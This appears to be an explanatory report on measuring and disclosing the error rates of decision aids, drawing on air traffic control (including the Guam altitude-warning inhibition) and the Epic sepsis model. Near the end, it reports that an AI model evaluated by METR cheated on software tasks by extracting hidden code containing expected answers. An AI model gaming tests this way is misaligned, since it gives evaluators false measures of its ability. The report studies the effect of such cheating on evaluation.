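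Even the counts did not protect people from the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong and disagreed with them, people in every group deferred to it about half the time. The system made some of these mistakes with high confidence. It called one cancer benign with an uncorrected confidence of 94 per cent, although 86 per cent of the participants had initially judged it correctly. A calibrated tool will still make some confident errors, and displaying that confidence can only make them more persuasive.

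Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no reliable benefit from showing probabilities. In one experiment, people solved visual puzzles with an AI system that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Those who saw its probability for every possible answer scored 60.5 per cent, the highest of any group, but not significantly higher than the score of those who saw only its chosen answer. In another experiment, on questions from a law-school entrance test, people who saw the probabilities scored 47 per cent and those who saw only the answer scored 48.5. A written explanation from the AI system raised the score to 72.5 per cent. Unlike a percentage, an argument about a logic question is something people can check step by step.

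The researchers had chosen the puzzles so that four answers in ten would be wrong. The probabilities may therefore have been too high for this set, even if they were accurate for puzzles in general. The probabilities still held information that people did not use. Cohen and colleagues later calculated that accepting the system's answer when its first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeping the person's answer, would have scored 69.5 per cent. They tested this rule on answers they had already collected, so it might do less well on new ones.

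### Workload, time and skill with numbers

The choice of form matters most when an operator cannot check everything. The FAA volunteers benefited from knowing the conditions only in busy scenarios, and Du and colleagues' students improved at the joystick task, not at the task the detector supported. A planner with a quiet shift and several routes to compare may do almost as well with any of the four forms, or with none, but a controller with a full sector needs to know when she can accept a recommendation, or the absence of an alert, without checking it.

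Time pressure also rules out forms that need arithmetic. Detection rates belong in the specification, where an engineer can combine them with local traffic figures before the shift begins. During the shift, the controller can use a condition she has already learned or a confidence display she can read at a glance, as the pilots did. A written explanation that helps with a logic question is unlikely to help her with a conflict two minutes away, though a traffic manager planning two hours ahead might have time to read one.

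Skill with probabilities matters, but general education seems to be a poor substitute for a usable format. Du and colleagues' students could calculate a detection rate and still not act on it. Most of Cao and colleagues' participants were young and well educated, but they adjusted to the system's confidence only if they saw counts. People who described themselves as more familiar with statistics may have been more willing to switch to the system's answer. Switching usually helped, because the system was right on 80 per cent of the images and the participants alone on 53 per cent, but their willingness to switch is not evidence that they could tell the system's correct answers from its wrong ones.

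For the controller's conflict tool, these results favour teaching a few conditions in training and giving her counts for her own centre, such as "15 of 100 alerts are real". Showing confidence for each alert could help more than either. It has the strongest support from professionals, but only from one experiment with 30 pilots. It also requires the most from the developer, who has to show that the percentages are right for the controller's traffic. Li, Yang and colleagues had no group without a confidence display, so their results do not settle whether a badly calibrated percentage is worse than none, but they suggest that the controller would probably not notice that it was wrong.

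## Why is a system of unknown error hard to adjust or improve?

A controller can allow for her tool's errors, for instance by keeping aircraft further apart than it advises. Her agency can change the alert threshold, install a better version, or let her alter the tool's answers. Each of these changes depends on different error figures, and people often make them without those figures.

### Allowing for the error

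Suppose the controller is spacing a stream of aircraft so that they cross a point at least five miles apart. The aircraft fly at 480 knots, or eight miles a minute, and a tool predicts the gap between each one and the next. Engineers have compared the predictions with recorded traffic and found that the predicted gap is, on average, one mile larger than the true gap. This constant part of the error is the tool's *bias*. The errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of one mile, which is their *spread*.

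She can subtract the bias, but she has to cover the spread with a margin. A margin of two standard deviations keeps the true gap above five miles about 97.5 per cent of the time, which may be enough for a plan that she can correct as the aircraft get closer. On her display she should therefore aim for a gap of

minimum + bias + 2 × spread = 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 miles

The true gap will then average seven miles, and about 69 aircraft an hour can cross the point.

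Without these figures, the controller can only guess what gap to aim for. If she aims for eight miles and the spread is really three miles, about a quarter of the true gaps will be less than five miles. If she cautiously aims for 12 miles when eight would have been enough, the true gap averages 11 miles and only about 44 aircraft an hour get through.

A controller can't work out the right adjustment from a single combined error figure. The tool above has a root-mean-square error of 1.4 miles. A tool that shows the gap one mile too small, with the same spread, has the same root-mean-square error, but with that tool she should aim for six miles on the display instead of eight.

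She could try to estimate the bias and the spread herself. If she records 25 predicted gaps and the true gaps that followed, she can usually estimate the bias to within 0.4 miles, and her estimate of the spread will be uncertain by about 30 per cent. The controllers in the NASA simulation did something like this informally, but the error they dealt with was steady and they saw the result for every aircraft.

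Air traffic control as a whole relies on margins of this kind. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems*, Daouk (2002) attributes its remarkable safety partly to large error margins, such as those in the separation minima. She adds that this safety has meant considerable delays and wider spacing than necessary. An agency that wants to reduce the spacing has to know how much of the margin its tools' errors use up.

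### Changing the threshold

If controllers complain about false alerts, an engineer can make the threshold stricter, but this also causes more misses. With the invented conflict tool described earlier, moving from the middle setting to the strict one would cut false alerts by 63 per cent and double the misses. The engineer could truthfully report the drop in false alerts, but could not report the rise in misses unless somebody had measured them.

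The FAA made a much cruder change of this kind on the Pacific island of Guam. Its minimum safe altitude warning alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. The Guam system originally covered everything within 55 miles of the radar and produced many nuisance alerts. In March 1993 staff prepared new settings that switched off the alerts within 54 miles, and these took effect in February 1995. The warning then worked only in a ring one mile wide, less than 4 per cent of the original area.

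On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit high ground about three miles from Guam's airport while trying to land at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and his crew's failure to monitor it. The Board listed the FAA's inhibition and poor management of Guam's minimum safe altitude warning system as contributing factors.

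Investigators ran a simulation with the original settings and found that the warning would have flashed and sounded 64 seconds before impact. The Board concluded that this was long enough to save the aircraft, which seems plausible but not certain. By then the pilots were talking to the airport tower, which had no working terminal radar display, so the radar controller would have had to telephone the tower and the tower would have had to radio the crew. The radar controller had also stopped monitoring the flight. A separate system showed a visual warning on another of his screens six seconds before the crash, but he did not notice it, and it came too late to help.

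The FAA restored the full warning 17 days after the crash, having adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, the inhibition had prevented about 16,000 nuisance alerts in two and a half years, and probably more, since the original settings may have been worse. It had also blocked every genuine alert within 54 miles. The quick repair suggests that a much better compromise was possible, although the FAA might not have been able to achieve it in 1993. Two years later, the agency was still waiting for a new digital map of the terrain.

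Anyone who understood the new settings at Guam knew that the system would miss every low aircraft within 54 miles, but nobody had to record this, justify it or review it. According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), local staff, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed on the inhibition as a temporary measure, but left no record of the agreement. An FAA evaluation in July 1995 listed the inhibition only as an "informational" item, which required no action, and the next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it. If the FAA had required both error rates for every change of settings, someone would have had to enter a miss rate of 100 per cent for low aircraft within that range.

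The FAA had already been warned about inhibited areas. In 1989 a Boeing 737 hit power cables on its approach to Kansas City, in an area where the altitude warning was inhibited to reduce false alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. The FAA replied in October 1993 that it had issued guidance to do so, and its technical centre delivered the Guam software three months later.

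Telling pilots about a change like this can at least limit the harm. At Aspen, in the Colorado mountains, the FAA had also taken the warning out of service because of false alerts, but it had told pilots. At Guam, the 1995 evaluation referred to a notice to pilots that investigators could never find.

### How many alerts does a comparison take?

An agency may prefer to replace the tool with a better version. To show that the new version is better, the agency needs error rates for both versions, each measured on enough cases.

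Suppose that 10 per cent of the old version's alerts are false and the new version reduces this to 8 per cent. Testers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement (the test's *power*) and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none (its *significance level*). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of alerts they need from each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

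where 7.85 comes from the bell curve and those two requirements. Here, n is 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200. The West African centre, with 315 alerts in eleven months, would need more than nine years to collect that many from each version.

A small improvement takes far more cases to detect than a large one. Testers need about 3,200 real conflicts per version to show that the miss rate has fallen from 10 to 8 per cent, which means about 320,000 encounters if one in a hundred is a conflict. They need only about 430 alerts per version to show that the share of false alerts has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent. FAA engineers cut the Conflict Probe's share of false alerts from 89.5 to 80.2 per cent, and testers could detect that improvement with about 230 alerts per version.

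Testers can save a lot of time by running both versions on the same recorded traffic. Both versions will be right or wrong together in most cases, and only the cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Suppose only the old version is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, and only the new version is wrong in 1 per cent. About 780 recorded cases are then enough to detect the same two-point improvement. This method requires the agency to keep the recordings and a working copy of the old version, and people to establish what really happened in each case.

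A manager who doesn't know a system's error and compares one month with the next can easily mistake chance variation for the effect of a change in settings. Managers tend to change settings after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better even if the change did nothing.

After the Guam crash, the FAA surveyed ten sites intensively and planned to use the results as a baseline for measuring future progress, according to the NTSB chronology. By then the system had been in service at some sites for about 20 years.

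### Updates that move the errors

An update can make a tool more accurate and still lead its users to worse decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

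They tested the idea with a game in which online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had labelled the objects at random, so nobody could learn to judge them unaided. But players could learn when the system was wrong, for example on every blue square. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also reject the advice and have the correct answer computed, which earned them nothing.

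Halfway through, the system's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some players the update was *compatible*, meaning that it removed old errors without adding new ones. For example, the system might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players did better than they would have without the update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that the old version had got right. These players did worse than they would have with the older, less accurate version, because they had to relearn the pattern of errors.

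The payments show how large the loss can be. Over 100 objects, a player who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts the 80 correct answers, rejects the 20 wrong ones, and earns $3.20. Suppose the new version's 15 errors all fall among the kinds of object that she trusts. Until she notices, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones:

65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 260 − 240 = 20 cents

If she had forgotten everything and accepted all 100 answers from the new version, she would have earned a dollar.

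New errors seem to be common when developers retrain a model. Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved all six models overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40 to 76 per cent, which means that one new version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases its old version had got right.

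Developers can reduce the problem if they know which cases the old version handled correctly. Bansal and colleagues added an extra penalty during training for errors on those cases. A small penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average, but the size of the improvement varied widely between users.

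The game differs from a control room because its players found out immediately whether each answer was right and had no other information to use. Controllers learn a tool's pattern of errors much more slowly, so they may have less to unlearn when it changes, but they will also take longer to notice the change. Telling them that accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 per cent would not help them notice it, and could encourage them to rely on the tool more while its new errors are still unfamiliar. They need to know the conditions in which the new version is worse than the old one.

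### Letting people adjust the answer

People often refuse to use a forecasting formula once they learn that it is imperfect, even when it forecasts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would be more willing to use such a formula if they could modify its forecasts.

In the first of their experiments, 288 people at a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not alter its forecasts. The share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to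 ten percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. About 70 per cent of those who could make adjustments chose the model, compared with 47 per cent of those who could change nothing. The share was almost the same whether the limit was ten, five or two percentiles. People seem to care much more about having some control than about how much they have.

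In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than those who could not. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the gain to more people using the model, so it doesn't show that the adjustments improved the model. They also cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse, and report that, in a third experiment, limiting the adjustments led to better forecasts in the long run.

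The participants had little basis for a good adjustment because they knew the size of the model's average error, but not whether the model tended to be too high or too low, or for which students. If adjustments are limited to two percentiles, they can raise the average error only from 17.5 to 19.5, even if every one goes the wrong way.

These results complicate the case for disclosing a system's error. Everyone in the first experiment knew the model's average error, yet two-thirds of those who could not alter its forecasts rejected it, even though it forecast better than they did. People may also accept a tool because they can adjust it, but adjust it badly. An air traffic agency that lets controllers adjust a system's answers should compare the adjusted and unadjusted answers afterwards, and remove the option if it makes the answers worse.

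### Who may change what?

A strong argument against letting operators modify a certified system is that testers measured its errors with particular settings. If 50 controllers each choose their own threshold, the centre has 50 error rates that nobody has measured.

The argument does not justify a ban on all changes. In *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council argues that air traffic systems must evolve while in service, because traffic grows and technology changes. A tool that nobody can adjust may also end up switched off, as happened at the approach unit that IFATCA described. A ban on changes by controllers would not have prevented the Guam inhibition either, since the FAA's regional office approved it and the FAA's technical centre wrote the software.

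It makes more sense to divide authority over the tool. A controller should be free to decide how to use its output, including how much margin to add and whether to follow the advice. The FAA standard of 2003 supports this, since it requires designers to leave the user in command and recommends a means of override. Her choices don't change the tool's settings, so the published error figures still apply. She should tell colleagues about any margin she adds, because the next controller might otherwise add another.

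Local managers have good reason to adjust thresholds and inhibited areas, because terrain and traffic differ between sites. These changes alter the error rates for everyone at the site, so managers should work within limits and record the reason for each change, its expected effect on misses and false alerts, and the date it expires. In 1997 an FAA order allowed facilities to inhibit the altitude warning temporarily and required a brief written report, but the inhibition at Guam lasted two and a half years.

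Staff also need clear instructions and an independent check. After the crash, the FAA questioned more than 100 air traffic staff about the warning. According to the NTSB, most knew little about its settings, and they disagreed about who had authority to change them. The review also found alert altitudes hundreds of feet too low at two facilities, because staff had entered heights above the ground instead of the heights above sea level that the software required.

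Only designers should change how the tool makes its predictions. The FAA standard requires them to test automation with representative users in a realistic setting before it goes into service. If they also tested every update this way, with controllers who knew the old version, they would have a good chance of finding new errors that mislead experienced users.

Daouk argues that engineers can change a system safely only if its original designers wrote down their reasons and assumptions. When the FAA prepared new software for Guam in 1996, it carried over the "temporary" inhibition from the previous version.

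## Why may the stated error rate not hold in use?

Engineers measure a tool's error rate on one set of cases, and a controller relies on the measured rate for different ones. If the tool does worse in her sector than in the test, a published figure could lead her to trust it too much, and she might have been safer with no figure. This is the strongest objection to disclosure. In a well-documented hospital case, a widely used warning tool performed much worse than its maker had stated.

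### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

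Epic stated the model's accuracy as an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so a perfect model has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows their results at an alert threshold of 6.

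| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. The absence of an alert gave little reassurance, since it lowered the chance of sepsis only from 6.6 to 5.4 per cent.

Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers' threshold of 6 was low, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that nurses and attending doctors would need a higher one. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at 6, and it would not have changed the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

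Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the study lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals must do before they use the model. This is a better objection, but in making it Epic concedes that the stated figure may not apply until a hospital has done that work. Epic's third point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is one patient for every 38 alerts. By the cost rule, the alerts are worthwhile if missing such a patient does more than 37 times as much harm as a needless check, which is quite possible.

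An honestly reported error rate can fail to hold in use when the developer and later evaluators define the outcome differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh explained, without accusing Epic of a mistake, that Epic and his Michigan research team had defined sepsis and its starting time differently.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it.

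| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that are true at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's AUC held up well, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Yet a hospital that knew only the AUC could not have predicted that at least 74 per cent of its alerts would be false. It also could not have relied on another hospital's threshold to give the same results. A score of 37 caught 60 per cent of cases at Emory but would have caught a smaller share at Michigan.

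### Different patients and missing data

As with aircraft conflicts, the rarer the event, the smaller the share of alerts that are true. If the first version kept its Michigan detection and false-alarm rates at a hospital where only 2 per cent of patients had sepsis, about 4 per cent of its alerts would be true, compared with 12 per cent at Michigan.

A hospital can't correct for this with the formula alone, because the detection and false-alarm rates usually change as well. The share of alerts that were true was only about half as large at Michigan as at Emory, even though Michigan had more sepsis, which by itself should have made the share larger. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of the model's first version at nine hospitals. It did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The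 researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people. An air traffic tool could have similar trouble in a sector where many aircraft are climbing and turning.

The mix of patients can also change within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts around each hospital system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before that case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43 per cent although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

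A stated error rate may also exclude cases with missing inputs, which is harder to notice. The second version's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice and ignored those scores. This removed 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test. The published detection rate does not apply to those patients, and their doctors had no reliable score.

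### Errors that cluster

The sepsis model works better in some parts of a hospital than in others. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) tested the model's second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in Massachusetts. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. An intensive-care nurse who knew only the overall figure would trust its scores too much.

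Errors can also cluster in time. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined a sepsis model's scores for 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, which had not retrained it. Nearly 14 per cent of scores in a patient's first two hours were high enough for an alert, compared with 2 or 3 per cent later.

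A hospital could truthfully publish very different error rates for the same system, depending on how it counts the scores. In one study, using each patient's highest score in the relevant period gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the alert burden. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alerts triggered the mute, which then blocked later, correct ones. A hospital that adds a mute has changed the tool, so it needs to measure the tool's errors again.

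### A changed version

By August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 health organisations used the second version of the Epic sepsis model and more than 100 still used the first, so a figure for the model could refer to either version. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Epic recommended thresholds between five and eight for the first version and a starting threshold of 25 for the second. Each hospital can retrain the second version, so there may be nearly as many models in use as organisations using it, and Epic's figures describe only the models it tested.

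### A faulty answer key

Testers can score a tool only if they know what really happened, and whether a patient had sepsis depends on the definition used. For the first version of its sepsis tool, Epic relied on billing codes to define the condition, but hospitals assign these codes in different ways. For the second version, it adopted a consensus definition called Sepsis-3. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first version.

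Dutta and colleagues applied three accepted definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits. Under one definition, there were 5,832 cases and the model's AUC was 0.89; under another, there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85; under the third, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94. The model and its scores were identical each time.

Sepsis-3, as researchers usually compute it from records, also requires that doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis and nobody noticed, the records won't show that the doctors or the model missed it. The West African list of alerts had a similar gap for missed conflicts. In both cases, the missing events are the ones where a warning would have been most valuable.

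### Users who change the outcome

Doctors often suspect sepsis and order tests or treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that this happened in 85 per cent of 3,766 sepsis cases at Michigan. The prediction model's inputs include some of these orders, so it could partly be detecting the doctors' suspicion. The researchers therefore scored the model's first version three times, using progressively earlier cut-offs.

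| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5 per cent of alerts were true when 4.9 per cent of all patients had sepsis, so a patient with an alert was essentially no more likely to have sepsis than the average patient. Less information was available at that early stage, which may explain some of the decline. The second version seems to hold up better. Its AUC at Mass General Brigham was still 0.75 before doctors ordered a lactate test, which is usually one of the first signs that they suspect sepsis.

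Epic replied through Becker's Hospital Review that other hospitals had used the same model and reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44 per cent. This could be true even if Kamran and colleagues are right, because an alert that adds no new information may still remind a busy doctor to order antibiotics. The benefit would then come from the reminder and the local routine, so a hospital with a different routine could not count on it.

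Alerts can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which would make the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live. In air traffic control, alerts can have the opposite effect, because a controller who turns an aircraft in response to a correct alert can make that alert look false.

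### One error rate for a general-purpose model?

A sepsis model performs one task, but a general-purpose AI model can answer questions on almost anything, so the error rate each user sees depends on what they ask. Suppose a model gets 98 per cent of weather bulletin summaries right but only 70 per cent of delay calculations. A traffic manager who asks for nine summaries to every calculation will get correct answers about 95 per cent of the time, while a colleague who asks for equal numbers will get them 84 per cent of the time.

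Even on a fixed set of tasks, the figure can depend on a scoring decision. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

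| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It added that prompts and the exact wording of tasks may also affect how often a model cheats. Its judgement that the model was not far beyond others relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

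A benchmark's answer key can be wrong, which makes the error rates measured with it unreliable. SWE-bench Pro asks models to change real software, then runs tests to see whether the changes work. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), when it stopped using an earlier benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete solutions. AI-assisted reviewers found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249, but both looked only at 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed others.

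The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If 219 tasks are broken, 512 are sound. A model that passed every broken task would have solved only 368 of the sound ones, or 72 per cent. If all its failures were on broken tasks, it would have solved every sound one. Its true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 72 to 100 per cent, a much wider range than the usual 95 per cent confidence interval of 77 to 83 per cent.

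Someone who wants to use a general-purpose model as an adviser should ask for its error rate on each kind of question, along with the model version, prompt and scoring rule used to measure it. A coding benchmark is a poor substitute for testing the model on the questions she will ask. The benchmark also measures how well the model works alone, but she needs to know how many of its errors she would fail to catch.

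### Estimates and guarantees

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples from the same source. It accounts for chance in which cases the testers drew, but not for a different hospital, a new version of the system or a faulty answer key. If any of these makes the estimate wrong, testing more cases only narrows the interval around the wrong value. METR's usual scoring rule gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours, and the estimates from its two other scoring rules both fell outside it.

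Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 was also a confidence interval, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 11 independent results for the first version. These results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's interval. Their pooled average was 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70.

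That second interval describes the average across hospitals, not the range a manager can expect at her own hospital, and five of the 11 results lie outside it. For her own hospital she needs a *prediction interval*, which includes the differences between sites. A rough calculation from the spread of the 11 results gives 0.50 to 0.79, which ranges from useless to fairly good. Even this may be too narrow, because nine of the results came from one study and the other two from overlapping periods at Michigan.

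A guaranteed bound, unlike an estimate, follows by logic from stated assumptions and has no exceptions while they hold. If a display rounds altitude to the nearest hundred feet, rounding adds at most 50 feet of error. If the wind forecast is never wrong by more than 30 knots, and the aircraft keeps its heading and airspeed, wind error can shift its predicted position by at most one nautical mile in two minutes. A single 40-knot forecast error would break that guarantee. Probably no one could derive a useful bound of this kind for a sepsis score, so its developer can offer only estimates. The rule of three also gives an estimate, although people call its result an upper limit.

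### What it costs to check

Epic had published a figure for its model, so the Michigan researchers could compare it with their own and show that the model performed worse than stated. Withholding figures would make such failures harder to find, so the better answer to the objection is to check the figures locally.

Before putting the second version of the sepsis model into use, Mass General Brigham retrained it on about 250,000 visits, then ran it for five and a half months without showing clinicians the scores, so alerts could not influence the outcome. Dutta and colleagues do not report what this cost, but staff had to match the model's inputs to local records, write software to identify sepsis, and check a sample of patients by hand. Patients also get no benefit from a good tool while the trial runs. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that hospitals that already depend on an older version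 may not be able to go without alerts during a trial.

Small sites have the most difficulty checking a detection rate because they see few real cases. To estimate a rate of about 60 per cent to within five points, testers need about 370 real cases. Mass General Brigham had that many about every 11 days, but its two smallest hospitals together had only 102 in the entire trial and would need about 20 months. An air traffic centre with few real conflicts has the same difficulty. It could pool recordings from several centres, or shift recorded flights in time to create conflicts, as FAA engineers did, but it would then have to check again whether the test resembles its own traffic. The predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true, is much easier to check. If that share is about 15 per cent, reviewing 100 alerts is enough to estimate it to within about seven points.

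After deployment, the number of alerts is the easiest thing to monitor. In the COVID-19 study, the daily share of patients with alerts rose from 9 to 11, 15 and 21 per cent in successive weeks, so anyone watching it would have known within a fortnight that something had changed. But a rise in misses can't be seen in alert counts, so somebody also has to review cases in which the tool gave no alert. With the invented conflict tool described earlier, a reviewer would read about 940 of these cases to find one missed conflict. Reviewing the cases just below the threshold should find misses faster, but it won't give an overall miss rate.

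Each update needs new error figures, and if sites retrain the tool themselves, each site needs its own. A supplier that releases an update every month would replace the tool several times before a five-month trial finished. An agency can require fewer updates, or test each new version on stored recordings and keep the long trial for large changes.

For a general-purpose model, the equivalent is a private set of the agency's own questions, with answers checked by experts, which the agency reruns on every new version. The experts' time is the main expense, and the set will eventually need replacing. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data (contamination).

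## How are performance specifications communicated to the people who rely on them?

Even when an agency carefully measures its conflict tool's errors, controllers may not learn the results, because the people who measure the errors seldom train controllers. A buyer writes the requirement, a test team checks the tool against it, and other people write the manual, design the course and lay out the screen. Each of them can finish their work without passing on the error figures.

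### From requirement to display

Suppose a buyer requires a conflict tool to detect at least 95 per cent of conflicts. The test team runs it on 200 recorded conflicts and it detects 190, so it passes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate still runs from about 91 to 98 per cent. A tool with a true rate of 93 per cent would pass this test about one time in six. Controllers need the measured result because the figure in the contract is only a target.

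The acceptance certificate needs only the word "pass". The test report records that the tool detected 190 of 200 conflicts and describes the ten it missed, but those details stay in the report. If eight of the ten involved climbing aircraft, the controller would want to know that more than anything else in the report. But the people who write the manual may have only a list of functions that passed, and the course designers may have only the manual.

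Some evidence about training comes from *Human Factors Assessment of Computer and Web-Based Training for Decision-Support Tools* (Zingale, Masalonis and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed five courses on the FAA's traffic tools as part of the project that included the agency's rerouting experiment. Drawing on that review, Zingale and Woroch reported in the FAA's handbook in 2019 that the materials "did not typically provide information about tool reliability".

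The courses mostly taught people how to operate the tools. The one on a weather forecasting system concentrated on which buttons to press and explained little about why. Air traffic staff whom Zingale and Woroch interviewed called this kind of teaching "buttonology". A course on a tool that spaces out arriving aircraft did better, explaining why the tool might not offer a speed for a particular flight and what to do when it behaved unexpectedly. But users need training even more for wrong speeds, which look the same as right ones, than for missing speeds, which people easily notice and ask about.

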